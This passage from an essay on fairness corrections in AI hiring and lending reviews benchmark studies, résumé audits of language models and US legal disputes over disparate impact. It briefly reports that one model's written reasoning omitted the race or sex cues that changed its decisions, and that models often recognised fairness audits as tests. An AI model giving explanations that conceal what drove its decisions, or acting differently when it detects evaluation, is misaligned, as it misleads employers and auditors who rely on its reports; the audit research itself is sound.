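CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where groups should be treated alike)

A model needs both. The invented figures below show what each score can miss.

| Model | Correct distinctions, out of 1,000 | Unwarranted distinctions, out of 1,000 | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
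|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a debiasing instruction | 700 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| After it | 400 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Always distinguishes, correctly where it should | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An older benchmark would record the drop in unwarranted distinctions from 300 to 100 but miss the 300 questions on which the model now wrongly treats the groups as the same.

In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness tests but seldom reached 0.75 on the new ones. Models with more general knowledge scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

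The researchers then gave three of the larger models four standard debiasing instructions, such as a warning that the law forbids any use of protected characteristics. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, and most on the normative sets. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum, perhaps because a model instructed to be fair is more likely to grant one group's claim than to refuse both. Some correct factual answers also became wrong. After an instruction to be fair, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

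The factual errors are clear overcorrections, but a low score on the normative sets is harder to interpret. One set includes questions about whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black or White Americans to an occupation. Where Black Americans are underrepresented, the benchmark counts "Black Americans" as correct. A supporter of anticlassification would answer "neither", and the benchmark would mark that answer as a failure to notice a difference. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject the values behind some sets and advise against averaging the sets into one score. The suite also leaves out medical reasons for distinguishing between groups, such as those behind the sex and race terms in some risk scores.

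Newer models still have the problem, but they may be better at recognizing relevant differences than their answers suggest. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6, on the four normative sets. They suspected that models default to equal treatment because it is easier than working out whether a difference matters and what follows from it. So they had each model first decide whether the case called for equal or different treatment, and then answer the question.

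In 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, this method produced a higher DiffAware score than any of four prompts that asked for the answer in one step. The result suggests that some overcorrection comes from how people ask the question and that better prompts can reduce it. But some models took the same shortcut in the first step instead, and giving a model the right label for that step didn't always improve its final answer.

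### What résumé audits have found

In hiring, unlike in most of Wang's questions, an applicant's race or sex should usually make no difference. Researchers test whether a model meets this standard by giving it the same résumé under different names, a method they adapted from experiments with real employers. The largest recent experiment, at 108 big American companies, found that applicants with names common among White people were 1.6 percentage points more likely to hear back than those with names common among Black people.

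Some early tests of AI found the same prejudice in a stronger form. HR Dive describes a study led by Kyra Wilson that tested embedding models, which match texts by similarity. The models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and women's names only 11% of the time. Chatbots have mostly favoured women instead. *JobFair* (2024), by Wang and Wu, found that seven of ten language models were biased against men in at least one industry.

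Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés on a scale of 0 to 100 and summarised the results in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). All five models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points above White men, White women 0.22 above them, and Black men 0.30 below them. These gaps are small but matter near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, the gaps would raise a Black woman's chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lower a Black man's by 1.4.

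In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and repeated each choice with the names swapped, for jobs in 70 professions. The models picked the woman's CV in 56.9% of about 30,700 choices, and every model favoured women. Adding a line that gave each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and balanced the labels between the sexes, the preference disappeared. If the name alone decided a share x of the choices in the woman's favour and the two sexes won the rest equally often, then x + (1 − x)/2 = 0.569, and x is about 14%.

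A second study by Rozado, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Manhattan Institute, 2026), suggests that the preference depends on whether the outcome is desirable. The 20 models chose women in 56.4% of decisions about desirable outcomes, such as a promotion or a loan. When they chose whom to lay off, evict or blame, they picked men 51.3% of the time, close to an even split. Ethnicity made no significant difference in most models.

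Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether instructions against bias still work in more realistic conditions. When given only a résumé and a warning not to discriminate, the models treated candidates of different races and genders almost equally. The researchers then added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White candidates with the same résumés. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points, and every gap favoured Black or female candidates. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

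The models' explanations did not reveal the bias, so an employer who checked only the explanations would have missed it. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or sex, but never mentioned either in its written reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks also tried a correction inside the models, using four whose internal workings are open to researchers. They averaged a model's internal activity on texts about Black people and on texts about White people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, u. As the model reads a résumé, its activity v becomes

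v − (v · u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. The formula gives every candidate the same midpoint value for race, and the researchers did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

Unlike a bonus, this method doesn't need an estimate of the bias, which removes one common cause of overcorrection. It could still cause overcorrection if an operator left it on for every task, because a model that can't tell groups apart may also treat a hijab and a baseball cap as having the same legal protection.

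Audits that include models from 2026 have found smaller gaps or none. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles each, asking for a yes-or-no decision on an interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. One of those four, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, also showed no clear gap between men and women.

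*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and emergency care. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

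A finding of "no difference" is weak evidence unless the audit could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their audit by planting disparities in some of the rankings. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 but couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. With extra data, they ruled out a hiring penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but they couldn't rule out a penalty that large in lending or emergency care.

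### Why the audits disagree

*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) found that most of the mid-sized open models it tested favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, whereas some other recent audits found that language models favoured women. The study used 332,044 real job advertisements and asked the models whether to call back a man or an equally qualified woman.

Differences between models explain only some of the disagreement. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored women above men in An's audit, yet it favoured men by 1.92 percentage points in the audit by Gao and colleagues. The two teams used different résumés and tasks, and perhaps different versions of the model.

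The amount of bias a test finds depends heavily on the task. When Rozado asked the models to rate the same CVs one at a time, women's advantage was negligible, and no single model showed a significant gap. When a model has to choose between two nearly equal CVs, even a slight bias can decide the result. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and their models tied every set of identical applications. Allowing ties could be one reason they found so little bias, though they also found none in rankings of unequal applications.

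The order of the candidates can matter more than their sex. In Rozado's comparisons of CVs, the models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time. *Fragile preferences* reports that GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position in 92.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman. An auditor who always put the woman first could mistake an effect of order for a preference for women.

The job advertisement can affect the direction of the bias too. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that the models recommended women less often for male-dominated jobs, and that the models' choices followed traditional stereotypes in the advertisements' wording. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, also suggests that the advertisement's wording and the task's framing may explain why audits find bias in different directions.

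Models may also behave differently when they can detect that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models requests they had answered earlier and asked what each had been for. The models called the request a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when it had compared identical applications, and 2% of the time when the applications varied in quality. This is a good reason to disguise an audit, but it doesn't prove that the models had hidden a preference, because they also declared a tie between applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood.

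An auditor's mistakes can look like bias in the model. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, ratings of Black applicants seemed to drop by 0.32 points. They then noticed that they had assigned the Black names in that part of the study to weaker applications. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

Finally, in *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The facts in the summaries hardly varied with the candidate's name, but the words of praise or doubt sometimes did, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. When another model used the summaries to hire in a simulation, decisions became less stable in both directions, which an audit of average gaps might miss.

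### What swapping names can and cannot show

If changing only the name changes a model's decision, that is differential treatment, provided the model is responding to race or sex and not, for example, to the social class the name implies. Supporters of anticlassification consider this enough reason to object. Gao and colleagues take that position and call a preference for either group unfair.

A model that passes the test may still treat people differently because of clues other than their names. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college alumni network, some models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The test also can't detect disparate impact, such as a model rejecting more of one group because of gaps in employment, since the résumés in each pair are otherwise identical.

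An audit that swaps the names on CVs cannot show whether a preference offsets an earlier bias. Suppose women tend to describe their achievements more modestly than men do. A woman whose CV looks the same as a man's would then be slightly better on average, and a small preference for her would make the model more accurate. If women and men describe themselves alike, the same preference makes the model less accurate. The audit gives the same result in both cases because it holds the CV fixed and doesn't measure how well anyone does the job. To tell the cases apart, an employer would need to track the performance of the people it hired, ideally including some it would otherwise have rejected.

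A model's preference for a group also doesn't necessarily cancel human prejudice against it. A model that favours Black applicants by 1.6 points at one company doesn't help a Black applicant whom a prejudiced manager turns away at another.

The test also can't show whether a bias was intended. Several teams suspect that the bias comes from post-training, when developers use human feedback and other methods to shape how a model responds. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and they suggest that efforts to remove bias during post-training may be the cause. An and colleagues think such efforts may have overcompensated. Gao and colleagues' timeline fits this explanation, but it includes only one model from 2023, and later models differ from that one in many other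 ways. Rozado does not commit to a cause.

Some of the details don't fit well with a deliberate correction. In Rozado's comparison of CVs, the preference for women was stronger in professions that already employed more women, whereas a designer who wanted to offset women's underrepresentation would have made it stronger in professions that employed fewer. It is also hard to see why a designer correcting for racism would lower the scores of Black men, as most of the models in An's audit did. These patterns seem more likely to be a side effect of training, mixed with ordinary stereotypes. Researchers could test this by auditing the same model before and after post-training.

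Google published its reasons for tuning Gemini, so people know that the pictures of Black Vikings came from a correction. Anyone who describes a model's preference for women's CVs as a correction needs similar evidence of what the model's developers intended.

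## Checking whether US law treats the correction as discrimination

In the United States, a developer who proves that a model favours women's CVs as a deliberate correction might also be proving illegal discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, forbids employers to treat people differently because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Good intentions are not a general defence. But leaving a gap between groups uncorrected can also be illegal, because Title VII covers disparate impact.

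### How the two duties conflict

Disparate-impact liability dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than White ones, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII whether or not the company had meant to discriminate.

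Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991. Once a worker shows that a practice has a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men. The requirement is legal only if the business needs it. Even a justified practice can be illegal if the employer refuses an alternative that works as well and excludes fewer people.

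Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an employer's training programme, and a single cut-off selects 70% of the men and 50% of the women. The women's rate is then 71% of the men's. Under guidelines from 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, generally treats a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of disparate impact. Selecting 60 more women would raise their rate to 56%, which is exactly four-fifths of the men's. But each of those women would have a 0.4 chance of finishing, the same as 200 men the employer would still refuse. If the employer picks the women because of their sex, those men have a complaint of differential treatment.

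The employer can lawfully avoid the conflict by proving that the scores predict who will finish, or it can look for another test that predicts as well and excludes fewer women. The conflict becomes serious when the employer can't tell whether a court would accept its evidence and adjusts the numbers to be safe. A disagreement about principle underlies this uncertainty, since the ban on differential treatment follows anticlassification while disparate-impact liability is closer to antisubordination.

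### Adjusted scores on a federal test

In the 1980s, the federal government promoted this kind of correction. State employment offices gave job-seekers the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) and referred high scorers to employers. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average. From 1981, the Labor Department encouraged the offices to convert each raw score into a percentile within one of three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. Critics called this race-norming. For instance, if a raw score of 300 beat 80% of Black test-takers and 45% of the third group, the office would report an 80 for a Black applicant with that score and a 45 for a White one.

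The Justice Department objected in 1986, and the government asked the National Research Council to study the test. The council's report, *Fairness in Employment Testing* (Hartigan and Wigdor, 1989), found that scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with supervisors' ratings, and that a single formula for everybody would not underrate Black applicants and was more likely to overrate them slightly. By the standard of calibration, their scores therefore needed no upward correction.

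But the council's committee also looked at people who could do the job well. Because the test was imperfect and average scores differed between the groups, able Black workers were more likely to lose a referral than equally able White workers. The committee thought this justified continuing to adjust the scores. The same disagreement arose over COMPAS 27 years later, and the committee's view matches that of the people who compare error rates.

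Congress sided with the other camp in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter" the results of employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The same Act made disparate-impact liability explicit while banning the most direct way for employers to avoid it.

The ban's wording contains no exception for adjustments that make a test more accurate. Read literally, it would stop an employer from raising the scores of the 150 women whom the training programme's test underrates, however good the evidence. Courts have not always read it that way. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a man sued the FBI after he did 29 push-ups and failed a test that required 30 from male trainees and 14 from female trainees. A federal appeals court held that fitness standards may differ by sex if they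 require the same level of fitness from men and women, and sent the case back for the trial court to apply that rule. Under that rule, 30 and 14 push-ups could count as the same standard, much as a COMPAS score of seven for a woman and five for a man represent about the same risk. But the court relied on physical differences between men and women, so its reasoning is unlikely to help anyone who adjusts scores by race.

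The Act also doesn't define an employment-related test. A model that grades applicants' answers looks like one. It is less clear whether LinkedIn's re-ranking counts, because it reorders search results, usually before anyone has applied for the job.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of White candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. No Black candidate ranked high enough for any of the posts then open. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 White and one Hispanic, then sued the city.

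The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The majority held that discarding results because of the race of the people who did well was differential treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The difference in pass rates was not enough, even though the ratio between them was far below four-fifths. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally good exam with less disparate impact.

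Justice Ginsburg's dissent argued that the city had such evidence. An old union contract set the written part at 60% of the mark, and nobody had shown that this weighting picked better officers. Ginsburg also thought the majority had made it too hard for employers to obey one part of the law without breaking another. An employer that waits until it can prove its own test illegal will have produced most of the evidence needed to sue it.

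The distinction in *Ricci* between designing a test and discarding its results may be the most useful part of the case for designers. The majority said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A company does something like this when it compares several models on old data and chooses one that predicts well with a smaller gap. A company that ranks real applicants, dislikes the list and reorders it by race is closer to what New Haven did. The line is harder to draw when a company retrains its model every month, because a ranking it rejects one month becomes evidence for designing the next model.

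The Court decided the case under Title VII, so it did not say whether disparate-impact liability violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Justice Scalia thought the Court would eventually have to answer that question, and the Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) quotes his warning of a "war between disparate impact and equal protection." Scalia reasoned that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pass laws that make employers do so. He suggested that disparate-impact liability might survive as an "evidentiary tool" for exposing employers who discriminate on purpose.

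### *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*

The Supreme Court then made race-conscious remedies harder to justify in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). Two universities had considered applicants' race to admit more diverse classes. Courts apply *strict scrutiny* to such policies, which means the university must have a compelling aim and must need to use race to achieve it. The Court found that both universities failed this test.

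Several of the ruling's reasons can be used to check a corrective bias. The court found that the universities' aims, such as training future leaders, were too vague to measure. Places were limited, so a preference for some applicants counted against others. The policies also assumed that people of one race think alike, and they had no "logical end point". Measuring the size of a correction and setting a stopping rule addresses the objections about vague aims and the lack of an end, but if places are limited, the correction still takes some from other applicants.

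The Court still allowed remedies for "specific, identified instances of past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute". Ho and Xiang propose basing the size of a correction on past discrimination, as in government contracting, to fit this exception. But the exception is narrow, because much of the bias in training data comes from practices that no court has found illegal.

The 2023 decision applies directly to public universities and to private ones that take federal money. Title VII governs private employers, and the Court ruled in 1979 and 1987 that it allows temporary plans to bring in more Black workers or women. Those rulings fit poorly with the reasoning of the 2023 decision. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court also held unanimously that members of a majority group can prove discrimination under Title VII on the same terms as anyone else,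 so a man refused a job can sue as easily as a woman could. The Constitution gives the government somewhat more room to distinguish by sex than by race, but the 1991 ban on adjusted scores applies equally to both.

### Colorado's ban and its exemption

While these cases made corrections riskier, Colorado passed a law that pressed companies to prevent bias. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing, schooling and health care. It required companies that make or use these systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Companies that used a system also had to assess its impact at least once a year.

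The law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors" people because of a protected characteristic. The wording protected men and White people as well as women and minorities. The word "unlawful" suggests that a gap between groups counted as discrimination only if another law made it illegal. On that reading, the statute added a duty to look for discrimination more than a new definition of it.

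The definition then excluded systems whose sole purpose was "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". It also excluded a company's own testing for discrimination.

How much the diversity exemption allowed depends on what "pool" means. An employer that uses AI to find more women and invite them to apply expands its applicant pool, and the men who apply still compete on the same terms. Many opponents of preferences accept that kind of outreach. Separate cut-offs apply to people who are already in the pool, so they seem to fall outside the exemption. But a bank's customers are the people it has agreed to serve, so approving more loans to applicants of one race might count as expanding a "customer pool". If it does, the exemption protected the preference its critics feared. Either way, a state exemption could not excuse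 a violation of federal law.

Colorado's law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators delayed it until 30 June after companies complained and a special session failed to produce a compromise. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, in which he criticized state laws on algorithmic discrimination and singled out Colorado's as one that might force models to give false results. He also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

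### The xAI lawsuit

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado's attorney general on grounds of free speech, due process, equal protection and the limits on a state's power over interstate commerce. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI objects that the statute made companies distinguish between "discrimination that Colorado disfavors and discrimination that Colorado favors", as quoted by Fox News.

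The text of the law weakens the free-speech argument, because a chatbot counted as high-risk only if it made an important decision about somebody or was a substantial factor in one. Grok would not qualify by answering a question about history, though it might by ranking job applicants. The equal protection argument is stronger because it concerns the exemption for redressing "historical discrimination", which is hard to read as neutral between groups.

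The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, and the judge agreed the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, which also contains Title VII, gives the federal government a right to intervene in equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) attacked both the duty to prevent unintended disparate impact and the exemption, which it described as a "carveout for discriminatory algorithms". That description leaves out the statute's words about expanding a pool.

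Its argument against the duty goes further than its argument against the exemption. The government's complaint, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes, reasons that companies would have to watch for gaps between groups and act on them before any court had found a violation. Since some gaps are inevitable, companies would adjust their systems until the gaps disappeared, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". (The phrase means matching results to the population. It has nothing to do with calibration of scores.)

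Like New Haven, a company would have to guess at its liability before a judge ruled. The prediction is plausible for a company that wants the cheapest protection from lawsuits, but the statute required reasonable care, which a company could have shown without producing equal results, by finding lost records or replacing a bad target.

The court has not ruled on either argument. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and on 27 April the court suspended the other deadlines. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. It lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI had not yet filed.

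### What became of the exemption

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The exemption disappeared too, because the definition it qualified no longer existed.

From 1 January 2027, a new Colorado law requires companies to tell people when an automated system will influence an important decision about them. Someone who gets a bad result can ask to correct false data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". For discrimination, the new law refers to Colorado's existing laws. Both makers and users of a system may be liable under those laws, in proportion to their fault, and obeying the new rules is no defence.

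A Colorado employer that lowers its cut-off for women therefore has no state AI exemption and is subject to ordinary sex discrimination law. The change may matter less for outreach, because the new law excludes advertising and marketing from the decisions it covers. A company that uses AI to advertise a job to more women doesn't have to give notice under that law, though existing discrimination laws still apply. The change may matter more for testing, because a company that looks for bias in its own system creates evidence against itself. Under the old law, that testing at least clearly did not count as algorithmic discrimination. Connecticut encourages testing more, since courts there may count it in a company's favour, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Texas instead requires proof of intent.

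The lawsuit was still open when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its record on 16 November 2026, and xAI had not yet asked for the injunction. Its deadline is 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the new law. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* schedules a hearing for 26 October and adoption before 1 January. If Colorado adopts the rules just before 1 January, xAI will have until late January, so the law will probably take effect before the state can enforce it.

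xAI will also need a different case. Its easiest target was the exemption, which no longer exists. To win on equal protection now, it would have to show that a state violates the Constitution by applying its general discrimination laws to software.

### The Office of Legal Counsel opinion

The Justice Department soon made a similar argument against federal law. Its Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, concluded in an opinion dated 9 June that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked for its view.

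The opinion starts from Scalia's premise that the government may not require others to do what the Constitution forbids it to do itself. It then argues that the EEOC's guidelines make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, and so lead them to make decisions by race to avoid liability. It says the agency's approach works as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect intentional discrimination, imposing liability when the circumstances strongly suggest that an employer intended to discriminate.

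It proposes several limits to achieve this. Center for Workplace Compliance's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026) reports that common requirements such as aptitude tests would be presumed job-related, and that an employer would have to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. Under these limits, the employer with the training programme would have little reason to add 60 women. But they would also protect an employer whose model learned to predict "finishes within a year" and so turned away mothers who would have finished later, unless someone could show that the employer chose that target to exclude women.

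The opinion's legal support is indirect because it comes from two 2026 Supreme Court decisions about voting districts, *Louisiana v. Callais* and *Allen v. Milligan*. The opinion quotes a line from *Allen* about resolving a tension with "our color-blind Constitution", but replaces the original subject with Title VII in brackets. The Court may well accept the comparison, but hiring is importantly different from drawing electoral districts because employers can often reduce a disparate impact by measuring ability better, which involves no decision about anybody's race.

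The factual premise is also only partly right. The GATB's adjusted scores and New Haven's discarded exam results show that organisations sometimes respond to a disparity by counting people by race. But in a test, the maker of the health-care algorithm greatly reduced a disparity just by changing what the algorithm predicted.

Even that sort of correction is not clearly safe under the opinion. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, the opinion treats race-neutral actions as intentional discrimination if they are "motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance". One authority it cites is Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case about a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, which the lower court had upheld. If the passage is right, two designers could make the same change to the same algorithm, and only the one who did it to select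 more Black patients would have discriminated. A designer who replaced costs with chronic conditions because costs measure illness poorly would have a good defense.

The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a change in legislation, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. However, other federal agencies usually follow the office's opinions. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that the opinion does not amend Title VII or eliminate private or state-law claims. If a hiring model rejects a woman, she can still sue for disparate impact, but she should not expect the federal government to take up her case.

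Companies that adjusted their systems to avoid such suits may now be sued for those adjustments. The Volokh Conspiracy's writer, who welcomes the opinion, suspects that the EEOC will sue firms that made race-conscious decisions to avoid liability. Such a case would put Scalia's question before the courts.

### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

Executive Order 14365 had also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to explain how federal law applies when states require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". On 1 July 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement, after a vote of 2 to 0.

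The FTC's statement rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and makes no claim about equal protection. As Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains, the FTC argues that AI companies advertise their products as giving the best answer they can and consumers believe this, so a company that secretly steers its model away from a correct answer has misled them. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that companies could break the law in this way by training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses.

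The word "secretly" matters because a company may be able to avoid deception by telling the truth about its model's aims, as the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) acknowledges. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a law firm's summary, also reads the statement as emphasising disclosure rather than prohibition. Defenders of corrections could want disclosure too, since a user who knows that an image generator varies the people it draws can allow for that or ask for something else.

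The theory works well where a correction replaces a right answer with a wrong one, as when debiasing instructions led models to answer factual questions incorrectly in Wang and colleagues' tests. It works less well for a request for a picture of someone walking a dog, because there is no correct answer to suppress.

It also tends to assume that the uncorrected output is the accurate one, but removing a bias can make a system more accurate. Civil rights groups have asked the FTC to drop the statement, and this assumption is the obvious part to challenge. For example, if a company sold the health-care algorithm as a way to find the sickest patients, the uncorrected version would be the misleading one. A race-blind model that misses diabetes in Asian patients has the same flaw. These examples don't refute the theory, since a company could use it to defend both corrections, but they are a reason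 not to suspect every safeguard against bias of reducing accuracy.

The objectors filed their comments on 31 July, the last day allowed. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal in *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), and the American Civil Liberties Union sent its own comment, *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected on different grounds. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". That objection is strongest for contested questions about history or politics. The FTC already judges whether companies' claims about their products are true, and anyone with the records can check a vendor's claim that its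 model predicts who will repay a loan.

The FTC also argues that federal law overrides Colorado's. Its announcement calls such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". According to Arnold & Porter, the proposal says that even Colorado's new law "poses many of the same concerns", because the prospect of liability for discrimination pressures companies to alter their models' outputs. But that liability comes from the state's existing discrimination laws. If it is enough to create a conflict with federal law, the same conflict exists in every state that applies its discrimination laws to AI.

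A policy statement is a weak instrument for this purpose. BCLP notes that it is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give, and courts usually look to statutes and formal regulations when deciding whether federal law displaces state law. The Federal Register lists the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed, and the commission had apparently not issued a final version by early December 2026.

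### Which corrections carry the most risk

The legal risk of a correction depends mainly on when and why it uses race or sex. The table is a rough guide to how these laws and arguments apply to the corrections a designer might choose.

| Correction | Does anyone's race or sex change their own result? | Main legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a target that measures the wrong thing | No | Little, if the reason for the change is accuracy |
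| Choosing, among equally accurate models, the one with the smallest gap | No | Disparate-impact law encourages it, but the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning could treat the purpose as discriminatory |
| A fairness constraint in training | Not directly, though features that reveal sex or race can | The same problem of purpose, with a stronger case for a rejected applicant who can show how the constraint worked |
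| Separate cut-offs or a points bonus | Yes | The 1991 ban, if the score comes from an employment test |
| Steering a chatbot's answers | Usually not, unless somebody uses it to make decisions about people | Deception, on the FTC's theory, if the company hides it |

The two bodies of law conflict most directly when an employer chooses among equally accurate models. The employer can lose a disparate-impact case if a rejected applicant shows that it knew of a model that predicted as well and excluded fewer women, and refused to use it. But if the employer adopts that model in order to select more women, a man could sue for differential treatment, using the reasoning of the June opinion. An employer that tests several models would be wise to record how well each predicts performance, and to choose one for a reason it could give to either applicant.

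The transplant credit uses race openly, and most hospitals take federal money, so the law at issue in the Harvard case applies to them too. The credit is easier to defend than Harvard's policy was, because it makes up for measurable losses and will end by itself. But the Court's exception covers remedies for *illegal* discrimination, and the old formula was standard medical practice that perhaps no court ever ruled against. A judge who applied the exception strictly could accept that the formula harmed these patients and still reject the credit.

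The law is also inconsistent about openness. In hiring, the 1991 ban most restricts separate cut-offs, the easiest correction to inspect. For products sold to consumers, the FTC's proposal would make hidden steering the greater risk. If a company sells one model as both a chatbot and a hiring tool, the disclosure that protects it from the FTC could become key evidence in a rejected applicant's lawsuit.

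## Checking whether EU law treats the correction as positive action

An employer in the European Union that lowers its cut-off for women treats men and women differently, as an American employer would by doing the same. It may have a defence called *positive action*, which covers measures that favour a group to prevent or make up for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. The defence is narrow, and most corrections that equalize results between groups probably wouldn't qualify. But many corrections may not need it, because an organisation that stops its own system from discriminating isn't necessarily favouring anybody.

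### A narrow exception to equal treatment

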